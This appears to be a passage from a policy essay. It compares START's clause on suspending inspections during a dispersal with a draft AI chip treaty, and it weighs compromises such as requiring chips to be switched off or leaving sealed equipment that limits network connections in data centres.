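START let a country suspend most inspections and notices during an operational dispersal, with no time limit. The draft AI treaty has no such clause. It allows emergency transfers of chips, and a country can withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. But withdrawal takes 12 months' notice, and during that time the country has to give up its covered clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

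Governments would probably want more freedom than this. In a war or a serious crisis, a country might fear that foreign inspectors were helping to target its data centres, or that attackers could hack into them through the monitoring equipment. It might also want its military to use the chips without being monitored.

A clause like START's would be far more dangerous for chips. After a dispersal, inspectors could return to the missile bases, and a correct recount would restore much of their confidence. A correct recount at a data centre would restore very little, because the owner could have trained a forbidden model while the inspectors were away and still have every chip in place with the right serial number. An owner with 100,000 H100s could do this in three hours.

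One possible compromise would let a country send inspectors away only if it switched the chips off. Satellites and electricity records could help confirm that a large site had stopped operating. But a government is most likely to want its AI systems running during a crisis.

A second compromise would follow START's treatment of missile factories, where monitoring continued during a dispersal. Inspectors could leave the data centre but keep sealed equipment there to limit the network connections between groups of chips. The country could go on using existing models. Inspectors would examine the seals when they returned, and a broken seal would prove tampering, though a training run might be over by then.
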